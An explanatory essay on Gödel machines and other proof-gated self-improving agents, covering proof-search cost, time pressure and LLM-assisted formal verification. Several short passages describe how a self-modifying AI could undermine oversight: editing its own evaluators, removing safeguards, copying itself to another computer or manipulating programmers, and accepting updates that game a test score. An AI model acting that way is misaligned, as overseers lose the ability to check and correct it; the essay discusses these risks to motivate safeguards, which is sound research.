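# When searching for a proof costs a self-improving agent more than acting

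## Why would an agent have to choose between proving and acting?

A self-improving agent is a computer system that can change its own program. Some designs allow a change only after the agent has found a mathematical proof that the change is good. Finding proofs takes computing time that the agent could usually use for its ordinary tasks, which keep arriving while it searches.

Suppose an agent plans delivery routes for a depot and can run only one job at a time. Its planner takes eight minutes to turn a list of parcels into a list of stops. The agent has found a new version that seems to produce the same routes in two minutes. Proving the new version correct would take about an hour, and the next list of stops is due in ten minutes. If the agent installs the new planner without a proof, the list will probably be ready early, but there is some chance that the code contains an error nobody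 has noticed. If it works on the proof first, the vans will leave without a list. It can also run the old planner now and work on the proof later, which is sensible here only because the old planner still finishes in time. But if a new list is due every ten minutes, the old planner leaves only two minutes in each ten for the proof, so the agent will take five hours to finish it and will have to use the slower planner until then.

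### Agents, programs and proofs

An agent is usually defined as anything that receives observations and produces actions. Russell and Subramanian's computer science paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent's outward behaviour from the program that generates it, and the program from the machine that runs it. The machine can execute only so many instructions per time step, so a program often has no decision ready when the step ends. The agent then takes a null action for that step while the world keeps changing. An agent that is deliberating, or computing which action to choose, therefore looks from the outside as if it is doing nothing.

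Utility is the number the agent should make as large as possible. Russell and Subramanian define it over the whole history of the world's states, so the same action can be worth a great deal at 9:00 and nothing at 9:15. Their example is a chess program that always works out the best move but loses on time because it ignores its clock.

A rewrite is a change the agent makes to its own program. A proof gate is a rule that lets a rewrite through only after a formal proof that it meets a stated condition. The default policy is whatever the agent does in the world in the meantime. The depot agent's default policy is to plan with the old planner.

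A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each statement either is an axiom, which the system assumes to be true, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. For proofs about a running program, the axioms have to cover what each machine instruction does to memory, what the code is at the start, how the environment may respond, and what counts as utility. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, gives a sample hardware axiom stating that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one at each step, barring overflow or a jump. To prove that its new planner is correct, an agent has to combine statements of about that size.

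Checking such a proof is easy. A program compares each line with the axioms and rules, so the work grows roughly with the length of the proof. In Schmidhuber's design, checking is trivial because the instructions that modify a proof cannot insert an incorrect line. Finding the proof is much harder. A brute-force searcher generates all proofs in order of size, which takes time exponential in the size of the proof it is looking for. If ten continuations are possible at every line, there are 100,000 candidates five lines long and 10<sup>20</sup> candidates twenty lines long, while the checker's work grows only from five lines to twenty. Better search methods exist, but search still takes up nearly all of the hour in the depot example.

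One party can search for a proof while another checks it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that accepts an update only if it comes with a certificate that a fixed proof system can check. Checking takes very little computation, but someone still has to find the certificate. If the agent does this on the same processor that plans the routes, the search takes up the hour it could have spent planning.

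### Why anyone would want a proof gate

Most systems that update themselves today don't use proofs. In the common pattern that Moser and colleagues describe, an agent proposes a code patch or a new prompt, and a test suite, an automated reviewer or a model trained to score results accepts or rejects it. Tests usually take much less work than proofs, so requiring a proof makes sense only if it does something that tests do badly.

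Changes to the testing machinery are one such thing. Unlike an ordinary bug, a rewrite may damage the checks that someone would eventually use to find the fault. If the depot agent also uses its planner to schedule self-tests, a faulty planner may schedule fewer of them. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, notes that source control and institutional records secure the continuity of ordinary software from outside, whereas a system that can edit its own evaluators and validators acts on the machinery that would judge its later versions. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, says designers must ensure not only that a system starts out with safe properties, but also that it will not be motivated to remove the safeguards.

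Errors also pass down from version to version. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argue that if a system becomes far more capable by modifying itself, its eventual impact depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about those modifications. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) want independent risks from each self-modification to make up no significant part of the total chance of catastrophe. If every rewrite carries an independent chance *p* of a fatal error, the chance of at least one in *n* rewrites is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a thousand, that is about 10 per cent after a hundred rewrites and 63 per cent after a thousand. If the agent instead proves each rewrite safe from the same axioms, and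 those axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as safe as the first. The agent therefore runs the risk of false axioms once instead of a new risk at every rewrite.

Tests can also mislead without sabotage or bad luck. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each update raises the test score but lowers true performance. Suppose there are ten tasks and the test has a time limit. The starting program solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that the program used to solve slowly. After five updates, the test score has risen from zero to five, but the program solves only five tasks instead of ten. A gate based only on the test score would accept all five updates. The example is artificial, but a "faster planner" could make the same trade, replacing slow correct answers with fast ones on fewer tasks.

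How much a proof helps depends on what it is about. The AI researcher Bas Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute that designers cannot fully describe an agent's environment or foresee the environments it will meet later, and a proof about the environment they described may not hold in the ones the agent actually encounters. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede much of this. They suggest proof-like reasoning only for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, because a computer chip is highly deterministic, and they say their logic fits most of the world outside a chip poorly. It is reasonable to try to prove that the new planner returns the same routes as the old one, but not that the customers will be happier.

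### Proving every action, or only the rewrites

Some proof requirements block much more than others. A depot agent, for example, might have to prove that every action is good before taking it. To send a van to the harbour first, it would need a theorem about traffic. Until it had one, it would produce only null actions and the vans would stay in the yard. If no such theorem followed from its axioms, they would stay there permanently. This agent would face the choice between proving and acting at every moment, and the requirement would always make it put proving first.

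An agent that must prove only its rewrites can keep acting when it finds no proof. It sends the vans out by its default policy, which needs no proof and, in a Gödel machine, can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein similarly suggest something like formal verification for potentially dangerous self-modifications and more generic reasoning for most other purposes. They compare this with autopilot software, for which engineers often use formal methods because they want extremely high reliability. If the search fails, the agent loses the computing steps it spent and goes without the improvement. The loss depends largely on its time share, the fraction of its steps that goes to proof search instead of the default policy.

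The default policy need not be crude. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz observed that under severe time pressure a general default can have a higher expected value than a computed result, and suggested that a system use its idle time to prepare responses to likely or critical situations. But nobody has proved that the default policy is good. A gate on rewrites protects the agent from making itself worse through its own edits, but it won't correct original routes that send vans over a closed bridge.

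The line between an action and a rewrite is also less sharp than the depot example suggests. Learning changes an agent's memory, and so its behaviour, without changing its code. An agent might also write an improved copy of itself to another computer, or persuade a programmer to make the change. Soares and Fallenstein treat building a more intelligent successor as the same problem as self-modification, and Demski names manipulative influence over humans as another way for a system to lose its safeguards. A gate that checks only the agent's own code file would miss both, so a designer has to decide which actions count as rewrites before the gate is much use.

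### Three kinds of time pressure

What an hour of proof search costs depends on how the world charges for delay. Russell and Subramanian distinguish three cases.

With a known deadline, an action is worth the same at any time before the deadline and nothing afterwards, as with handing in an exam paper. If nothing else needs the processor, the agent loses nothing by waiting for a proof that will certainly arrive in time, while a proof that will certainly be late is worthless. The agent could therefore decide whether to search by comparing the time the proof will take with the time left, but it usually doesn't know how long the proof will take.

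Delay can also have a steady cost per unit of time, as when a taxi waits outside or a lawyer charges by the hour. There is no deadline after which the proof becomes useless, but each extra minute of searching must be worth at least what it costs. Russell and Subramanian add that, strictly speaking, no environment stays like this forever, because utility has a finite range and cannot keep falling. It is a good approximation when delays are short and costs are small.

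Often an agent doesn't know when its deadline will come, and has at best a probability for each possible time. Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. It must send each letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next letter arrives, and the intervals between letters vary at random. The machine can detect the next letter coming and immediately act on its best answer so far. A researcher who keeps polishing a paper while a rival may be about to publish the same result gets no warning before the paper suddenly loses much of its value.

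An unknown deadline is a particular problem for proof search because an interruption can leave the agent with an unfinished proof. Horvitz complained that research on algorithms tends to treat a result as either complete and valuable or incomplete and worthless, when a partly sorted file, for instance, may be quite useful. He wanted methods whose answers improve steadily, so that stopping early lowers their quality only a little. A route planner can work this way, but proof search mostly cannot, because the agent may be able to reuse some intermediate results but can't rewrite itself until the proof is complete.

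### Counting the cost of thought

The idea that a rational agent should account for the time and effort its own thinking takes is older than any of these designs. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that economic actors have limited time and ability to deliberate, and proposed the study of bounded rationality. He worked mainly on "satisficing", which means deliberating only until an option meets a preset level of aspiration. In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one would improve the final move. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit James Matheson with the same general idea in the same year. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", to distinguish it from type I, which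 ignores those costs.

This is awkward to put into practice, as a small example from Schwarz's textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* shows. An agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which turn has the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating takes effort and still ends in one of the two turns. So whichever turn is better by the agent's own beliefs is also better than calculating, but the agent can't tell which turn that is without calculating. Russell and Subramanian raise a related objection to type II rationality, that working out which deliberation is worth the effort is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original decision. They propose instead to look for the best program that a given machine can run, a standard they call bounded optimality.

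The same difficulty faces an agent with a proof gate, since deciding whether a proof is worth looking for also takes time. This raises two questions. The first is when insisting on proof leaves the agent worse off, as measured by the utility the proofs are about, than a weaker requirement or none would. The second is which stopping rules, the rules that tell an agent when to stop deliberating and act, are both safe and tractable. A rule is safe if running out of time never lets a bad rewrite through, and tractable if the agent has the resources to apply it.

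## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber designed in 2003, rewrites itself only after it has proved that making the change has higher utility than carrying on as before. These proofs are about the program that produces them, so the machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves in 1931.

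### A problem solver and a proof searcher

The machine runs in steps numbered from 1 to *T*, the end of its life. It may not know *T* in advance. At each step, the hardware carries out one elementary operation. The machine's state, *s*, is the complete contents of its memory, and *Env* is the state of the outside world. Some parts of memory belong to the hardware, including the latest input and a clock called *time*, which goes up by one at every step.

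The software, *p*, starts with two parts that share the processor. A problem solver handles the machine's ordinary tasks and supplies its default policy, and a proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are worth making. The designer chooses how the two parts first divide processor time, but a rewrite may later change that division, the problem solver, or the proof searcher itself.

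Schmidhuber's usual measure of utility is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ *r*(*time*) + *r*(*time* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and E<sub>μ</sub> is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over possible futures. The vertical bar means that the expectation is calculated given the present state of the machine and the world. The machine doesn't need to know μ exactly, only a set of distributions that contains it. A designer who cares more about disasters than averages can use the worst case instead of the expected value.

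### What the machine can put into a proof

The initial software contains the axioms from which all the proofs start. They describe the hardware, the starting code and the utility function, and they set the cost of each instruction and the value of particular inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by three whenever two bits of memory that only outside inputs can change are both 1. Axioms about the environment can be as weak as "the inputs follow some computable probability distribution" or strong enough to predict every input. The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, which it needs to reason about uncertain outcomes.

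The software can contain axioms that describe the software itself without being circular, because a program can contain a full description of itself. Some programs, for example, can print their own source code. Such a program stores a template of its code with a gap in it, and fills the gap with a copy of the template.

The searcher doesn't write out proofs one symbol at a time. It runs small programs called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof as it goes, so a short program with a loop can produce a very long proof. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's state, but it can write only to storage set aside for the search. That storage includes *switchprog*, the candidate program that would carry out the rewrite if the machine ran it. Six special instructions change the proof or the candidate:

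- **get-axiom(n)** adds the *n*th axiom to the proof.
- **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies the *k*th rule of inference to theorems *m* and *n* and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit, the proof technique stops.
- **delete-theorem(m)** removes a theorem to free memory.
- **set-switchprog(m, n)** copies a stretch of the proof technique's working memory into *switchprog*.
- **state2theorem(m, n)** reads a stretch of the machine's memory and adds its contents to the proof, with a time label.
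- **check()** tests whether the latest theorem justifies running *switchprog* and, if there is still time, starts the switch.

The state2theorem instruction lets the machine observe a fact about itself instead of deriving it from the axioms. This can save a lot of work, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. Memory may change while the machine is reading it, so the instruction first checks whether the reading itself could alter the bits being read, and does nothing if it could. Even a successful reading takes time. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about step 7,775,555.

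### The target theorem

Before it can run *switchprog*, the machine must prove a statement of this form, the target theorem:

*u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = 1), *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)] > *u*[*s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = 0), *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>)]

The symbol *t*<sub>1</sub> is a particular time step, and *s*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) and *Env*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) are the states of the machine and the world at that step. The *switchbit* is a single bit of memory, initially 0, that must be 1 before *switchprog* can run. The sign ⊕ means "with this one bit replaced", so the two sides describe the same machine in the same world, except that *switchbit* is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The left side is the utility of handing control to *switchprog* at *t*<sub>1</sub>, and the right side is the utility of continuing to run *p*, including both the ordinary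 tasks and the search for other rewrites.

The theorem refers to a future step because a theorem about the present would be out of date by the time the machine had proved it. A proof technique can handle this by first predicting the relevant parts of memory at *t*<sub>1</sub>, such as which software will be running and which candidate will be in *switchprog*. It then proves that, if the prediction is correct, switching is better than not switching. The target theorem follows from these two results.

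Suppose the depot agent chooses step 5,000,000 as *t*<sub>1</sub> and completes its proof at step 4,900,000. The check() instruction confirms that the agent has proved the target theorem and that there is time to set *switchbit* to 1, then sets it. It waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. If the agent instead completes the proof at step 5,000,001, or too close to *t*<sub>1</sub> for the machine to set the bit in time, check() exits, *switchbit* stays at 0 and the old program keeps running. The late proof may be valid, but it concerns a time that has passed, so the agent needs a new target theorem with a later *t*<sub>1</sub>. A later *t*<sub>1</sub> gives the agent more time to finish its proof, but if it finishes early, it has to wait longer to switch to the faster planner.

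The proof only has to show which option has the higher utility, not the exact utility of either. As Schmidhuber points out, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes, if that time is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime.

### What the Global Optimality Theorem compares

Schmidhuber's main result about these rewrites is the Global Optimality Theorem. It assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms don't lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

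The proof is a few lines long. At *t*<sub>1</sub> the machine can either run the current *switchprog* or keep searching. The utility of continuing to search already accounts for every alternative the searcher might later find and the time needed to find it. If waiting for one of those alternatives were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine could not have proved it from consistent axioms.

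That last step needs slightly more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false. The depot agent might have an axiom that the harbour bridge never closes. This needn't contradict its other axioms, but the agent could use it to prove the value of a planner that sends every van to a closed bridge. For the theorem to hold in the real world, the target theorems the machine proves must be true.

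Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the depot agent would gain 100 units of utility over the rest of its life if it never changed its planner. Candidate A is a faster planner that would raise the total to 110, but installing it means deleting the proof searcher to free memory. If the agent keeps searching, it will find a better planner, B, next week, and its total will be 130. A greedy rule would install A because 110 is more than 100. The target theorem is that installing A now yields more utility than continuing to search. This is false, since 110 is less than 130, so an agent with true axioms cannot prove it. If a version of A left the proof searcher in place, the agent could use A for a week and then move to B, for a total of perhaps 132, and the target theorem for that version would be true.

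Now suppose the initial searcher is so slow that it would never find B within the agent's lifetime. Carrying on is then worth only 100, and the agent may be able to prove that it should install A and delete the searcher. This switch is also globally optimal under the theorem, although B is as good a planner as before. "Globally optimal" therefore means that waiting for this particular searcher to find a better program isn't worth it, even if one exists. A poor searcher thus makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to qualify. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem expresses optimality "with respect to whichever initial proof searcher we choose". Optimality also depends on the initial axioms, since they determine what the machine can prove.

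The theorem also sets no limit on how long the machine must wait for its first proof. The wait could exceed the machine's lifetime, and some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Until the first rewrite, the machine divides its time between proof search and acting in the proportion its designer chose, and nobody has proved that this proportion is a good one. If half the steps go to proof search, the depot agent's eight-minute planner takes sixteen minutes to produce a list. A new list is due every ten minutes, so the agent would fall behind before it had rewritten anything.

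### How the design deals with time pressure

Schmidhuber's first answer to the problem of time is that utility already includes it. Every instruction takes time, including those that search for proofs, and the sum of rewards stops at the end of the machine's life. So whether a rewrite is worth making depends on how much of that life remains. Suppose installing a new planner takes 12 minutes and saves six minutes on each list. It is worth installing with a hundred lists to go, but with only one left it takes more time than it saves, so the corresponding target theorem is false. A longer life can justify much longer projects. If a machine's lifespan is known to be 100 years, it might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

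The machine can also change how it uses its time. One of the simplest rewrites on Schmidhuber's list changes only the proof searcher's share of the time. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine may delete the proof searcher. It may also cut short its problem solver's deliberation. Schmidhuber imagines starting the machine with AIXI(t,l), a very general problem solver designed by Marcus Hutter, which has a huge set-up phase before it acts. If the machine could be earning rewards by pressing a lever, a short proof might show that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

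But all of these are rewrites, and each needs its own proof. If a depot agent misses deadlines because it spends 90 per cent of its steps on proof search, it can't reduce that share until it proves that a smaller one would be better, and it keeps missing deadlines in the meantime.

Schmidhuber's example of a more urgent decision is a trip to the supermarket. It is 8.00pm, the agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30pm. The agent's permanent goal is to maximise its future reward, which includes avoiding hunger. It has no time to work out the best route in every detail, but if it doesn't leave soon it will go hungry tonight. If its current policy doesn't include an evening shopping trip, it should make a very limited rewrite that sends it to the shop now. It can leave the details of the route and its plans for tomorrow until later.

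The value of a limited rewrite is often easier to prove than that of a complete one. If a rewrite affects only the next half hour, the two futures compared in the target theorem may be mostly the same, and the proof can concentrate on whether there will be food tonight. This makes a quick proof more plausible, but Schmidhuber doesn't write one out and says only that such near-future consequences should "in principle" be easy to prove. If the shop is ten minutes away, the agent has to choose a *t*<sub>1</sub> no later than 8.20pm and complete the proof before then. If it needs until 8.25pm, it stays at home with its old policy, even if the right decision was obvious. So the example supports requiring a proof before each rewrite only if the searcher can quickly prove that an urgent rewrite is worthwhile.

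The supermarket agent uses a relaxed target theorem, which replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The machine then changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change won't make things worse. The Global Optimality Theorem now guarantees only that the utility of switching is at least as high as the utility of waiting. Any proof of a strict improvement also proves the relaxed version, so the machine loses no opportunities by using it. However, it may replace its program with one that is no better.

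### One proof for all later rewrites

The target theorem must account for later rewrites as well as the first, because the first could replace the proof searcher, the axioms or even check(). Schmidhuber (2009) explains in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that the machine makes the first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later changes it makes possible. The utility of switching covers the rest of the machine's life, including anything the new software does to itself. If the new software would later accept a disastrous rewrite, the expected loss already lowers the utility of installing it.

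Schmidhuber describes this as a collapse of all "meta-levels" into one. A more conventional system might have one program that learns, a second that adjusts how the first learns, and a third that adjusts the second. Someone would have to justify each program's design separately, and no program would improve the top one. In a Gödel machine, the same test applies to changes in the route planner, the proof searcher, the way the machine chooses proof searchers, and the utility function. The machine can't adopt a utility function that awards it huge rewards for doing nothing unless it first proves that the change would be an improvement according to its present utility function.

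A single test doesn't make the proofs shorter. To justify a new proof searcher, the machine has to reason about which proofs the new searcher will find and which rewrites will follow. This may be manageable if the new searcher finds exactly the same proofs in half the time. If it works differently or uses different axioms, the machine may have to show that the searcher's future proofs will be reliable, and there are limits to what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

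### Attempts to build and extend the machine

The design leaves a lot for an engineer to work out. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The work was still unfinished in 2013, Steunebrink explained in the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His version had a Solver for ordinary tasks, a Searcher that looked for provably good rewrites, and a Scheduler that divided the time between them. The Searcher could read and change the code of all three.

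Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight to run these parts. Running programs in Sleight can inspect and change their own code and variables and those of other programs. The system divides computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself. By default, Sleight pauses a program during an inspection to avoid reading memory that is changing. Steunebrink considered this part of the engineering solved.

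The reasoning was much less complete. Steunebrink was still working on how to give the machine a formal description of its own operation, and it was unclear how well existing theorem provers could produce proofs about running code that had limited resources and included the prover itself. He also told MIRI that Löb's theorem, a result in logic about when a formal system can trust its own proofs, might be an obstacle.

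In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe another kind of self-improving program, which simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly. They then replace its evaluator and modifier. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose *t*<sub>1</sub> has not passed, and the new modifier is a proof searcher like Schmidhuber's. They prove that the resulting program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, in the sense that both start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and behave identically between rewrites. The Global Optimality Theorem therefore also applies to it.

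This equivalence isn't very surprising, because the two replacement parts contain the Gödel machine's proof gate. The definition of equivalence also doesn't count the extra computing time the simulation takes, so the result doesn't help an agent that is short of time. Zhang and colleagues also note that in both designs the text of the axioms is in memory that the program can rewrite, so only the requirement to prove that a change is good protects it.

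Several recent systems are named after the Gödel machine but don't require proofs. Zhang and colleagues mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code that directs a language model and depends on external benchmarks to judge the results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) still requires each update to pass a formal check, but replaces the proof with a statistical certificate, which is test evidence with a stated limit on the risk of error.

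## How expensive is the search for a proof?

A Gödel machine keeps its original program until its proof searcher finds a target theorem, and that search could take a very long time. Schmidhuber suggests a searcher he calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search, or BIOPS. It adapts universal search, a method the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised for problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

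### How BIOPS shares out its time

BIOPS searches among proof techniques, which are small programs that write proofs. Some of these programs never stop, so BIOPS limits the number of steps each one can run. It works in phases, starting again with larger limits in each new phase.

A technique's limit depends on its prior weight, which the designer sets before the search starts. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a technique *w* that is *l*(*w*) instructions long can have the weight

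*P*(*w*) = *K*<sup>−*l*(*w*)</sup>

If there are ten instructions to choose from, a technique one instruction long has a weight of 1/10 and a technique three instructions long has a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to no more than 1 because no complete program in BIOPS's language is the beginning of another. In phase *i*, BIOPS runs each technique whose weight *P*(*w*) is at least 2<sup>−*i*</sup> until it stops, makes an error or has used 2<sup>*i*</sup>*P*(*w*) steps. It erases each technique's temporary results before running the next.

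In phase 10, for example, 2<sup>*i*</sup> is 1,024. Techniques with one instruction get 102 steps each, those with two get ten, and those with three get one. Longer techniques get none yet. Every limit doubles in phase 11, and techniques with four instructions get their first step in phase 14. The search can end when a technique proves a target theorem and calls check().

Suppose a technique *w* takes *f*(*k*) steps to write the proof the machine needs, where *k* measures the proof's difficulty. Then *w* finishes in the first phase *i* in which 2<sup>*i*</sup>*P*(*w*) is at least *f*(*k*). In that phase, 2<sup>*i*</sup> is less than 2*f*(*k*)/*P*(*w*), since otherwise *w* would have finished one phase earlier. Because the weights add up to at most 1, running all the techniques in phase *i* takes at most 2<sup>*i*</sup> steps, and all the phases so far take less than twice that. The whole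 search therefore takes fewer than 4*f*(*k*)/*P*(*w*) steps, plus at most about as many again for erasing.

Schmidhuber states this result as O(*f*(*k*)), which means "at most some constant times *f*(*k*)". He can leave out 1/*P*(*w*) because it doesn't depend on *k*. The result also assumes that *w* would succeed within *f*(*k*) steps whenever BIOPS started it, which might not hold because a proof technique can read parts of memory that change while the machine is running.

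The constant can be enormous. If the language has ten instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long, 1/*P*(*w*) is 10<sup>20</sup>. A computer that runs a billion steps per second needs over 3,000 years to run 10<sup>20</sup> steps, and BIOPS may need about that long for each step the technique runs. If the technique takes a million steps to write its proof, the search could take three billion years.

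### Hutter's two systems

Schmidhuber compares the Gödel machine with two systems designed by Marcus Hutter that also depend on proof search. Both go through the proofs themselves in order of length.

The first, Hsearch, solves any problem that has a precise formal definition, such as splitting a whole number into its prime factors. It looks for proofs that some program solves the problem for every input within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the shortest time limit proved so far for the given input. Hsearch takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus a constant that depends on the problem but not on the input. The designer can make ε as small as they like.

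That added constant includes the time spent finding the proof. Suppose the depot agent used Hsearch to plan its routes, and the fastest provably correct planner took two minutes per list. With ε at 0.1, Hsearch would take at most 2.2 minutes plus the constant. If the constant were a million years, the guarantee would be useless for planning routes. Schmidhuber also objects that Hsearch wastes time looking for programs that work on every input when only the current one matters.

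Hutter's other system, AIXI(t,l), chooses actions in an unknown environment. In its set-up phase, it searches every proof up to some length *L* for programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. It keeps those that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per decision. Then, for each decision, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

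The set-up of AIXI(t,l) takes on the order of *L* × 2<sup>*L*</sup> steps, where *L* is the maximum proof length in bits. If *L* is 100, which is only enough for about a dozen characters of ordinary text, that is about 10<sup>32</sup> steps, or four quadrillion years at a billion steps per second. AIXI(t,l) has no default policy to follow during this time. Each decision after the set-up takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps, where *l* is the maximum program length in bits and *t* is the maximum number of steps each program can take. Even if *l* is 50 and *t* is 1, each decision takes about 13 days at the same speed.

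### Why an optimal search can be useless

All three searches are asymptotically optimal in some sense. This means optimal in how running time grows as problems get larger, ignoring constants. Suppose one route planner takes 10<sup>20</sup> × *n* steps for *n* parcels and another takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. The first is asymptotically better because its running time grows more slowly. But the second is faster for fewer than 10<sup>20</sup> parcels, so it is the better choice for any real depot.

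An agent's lifetime doesn't grow with the size of the problem. At a billion steps per second, a machine that lasts 100 years gets about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps, so a constant of 10<sup>20</sup> puts the proof out of reach. Schmidhuber writes that the constants in Hutter's systems are typically far above 10<sup>1000</sup>, and that this notion of optimality "can be misleading" because it hides them.

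Schmidhuber expects a Gödel machine to do better than Hutter's systems because it can rewrite its proof searcher, while theirs are fixed. It can also reuse earlier work, though only after its first success. Once BIOPS has found one target theorem, it can keep the successful technique and spend half its time on techniques that begin with it. If the next proof needs the old 20 instructions plus three new ones, the weight of the new technique depends only on those three. The constant is then about 1,000 instead of 10<sup>23</sup>, apart from a small factor for dividing the time.

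### When the shortest proof is too long

Even a perfect searcher would have to write the proof down, and some short statements have only extremely long proofs. How long depends on the axioms. In 1936, Kurt Gödel showed that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs by more than any fixed computable function. For any function *f* that a computer could calculate, such as *f*(*n*) = *n*² or *f*(*n*) = 2ⁿ, there is a theorem whose shortest proof has *n* symbols from the stronger axioms but more than *f*(*n*) symbols from the weaker ones.

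One example is a statement in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that means "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex symbols". A googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros. If such a short proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove by a finite calculation that it exists, and so prove the statement false. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true.

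That argument fits in a paragraph, and it becomes a short formal proof if "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is added as an axiom. Without that axiom, Peano arithmetic can still prove the statement, for instance by listing every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and checking that none is a proof of it. But any such proof has at least a googolplex symbols, more than any physical computer could store. The logician Harvey Friedman later found more natural examples, including a statement about sequences of trees (branching diagrams). Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has more symbols than the number written as a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

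Nobody has shown that useful rewrites need proofs like these, and most theorems that people care about have manageable ones. The result matters for a proof gate mainly because it shows that the length of a proof can depend on the choice of axioms. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine might add theorems it has already proved to its axioms. This can save work, but each added theorem shortens a later proof by at most the length of the theorem's own proof, since the machine could always copy that proof in. To shorten proofs as much as in Gödel's result, the agent needs axioms that it can't derive from the ones it has, and it has to trust them without proof.

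### What learned provers have changed

Much of the computation BIOPS needs comes from its prior weights, which treat every instruction as equally likely. If the searcher could guess each of the 20 instructions correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 right, and would need about eight attempts on average instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. Even if each guess took a trillion steps, the search would still take far fewer steps in total.

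A large language model is a prior of roughly this kind. It gives each possible next piece of text a probability and, if trained on enough mathematics and code, gives most of the probability to sensible continuations. It can also invent nonsense, but Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this does no harm here, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. An agent can therefore use an unreliable model to search for proofs, provided the checker is reliable.

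The usual example of how much work a proof used to take is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the verification company Theorem published security proofs for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to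 see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a statement that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, which Claude then tried to prove.

Formal proofs of software can be very long. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. It also says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way that the fuzz tests had missed.

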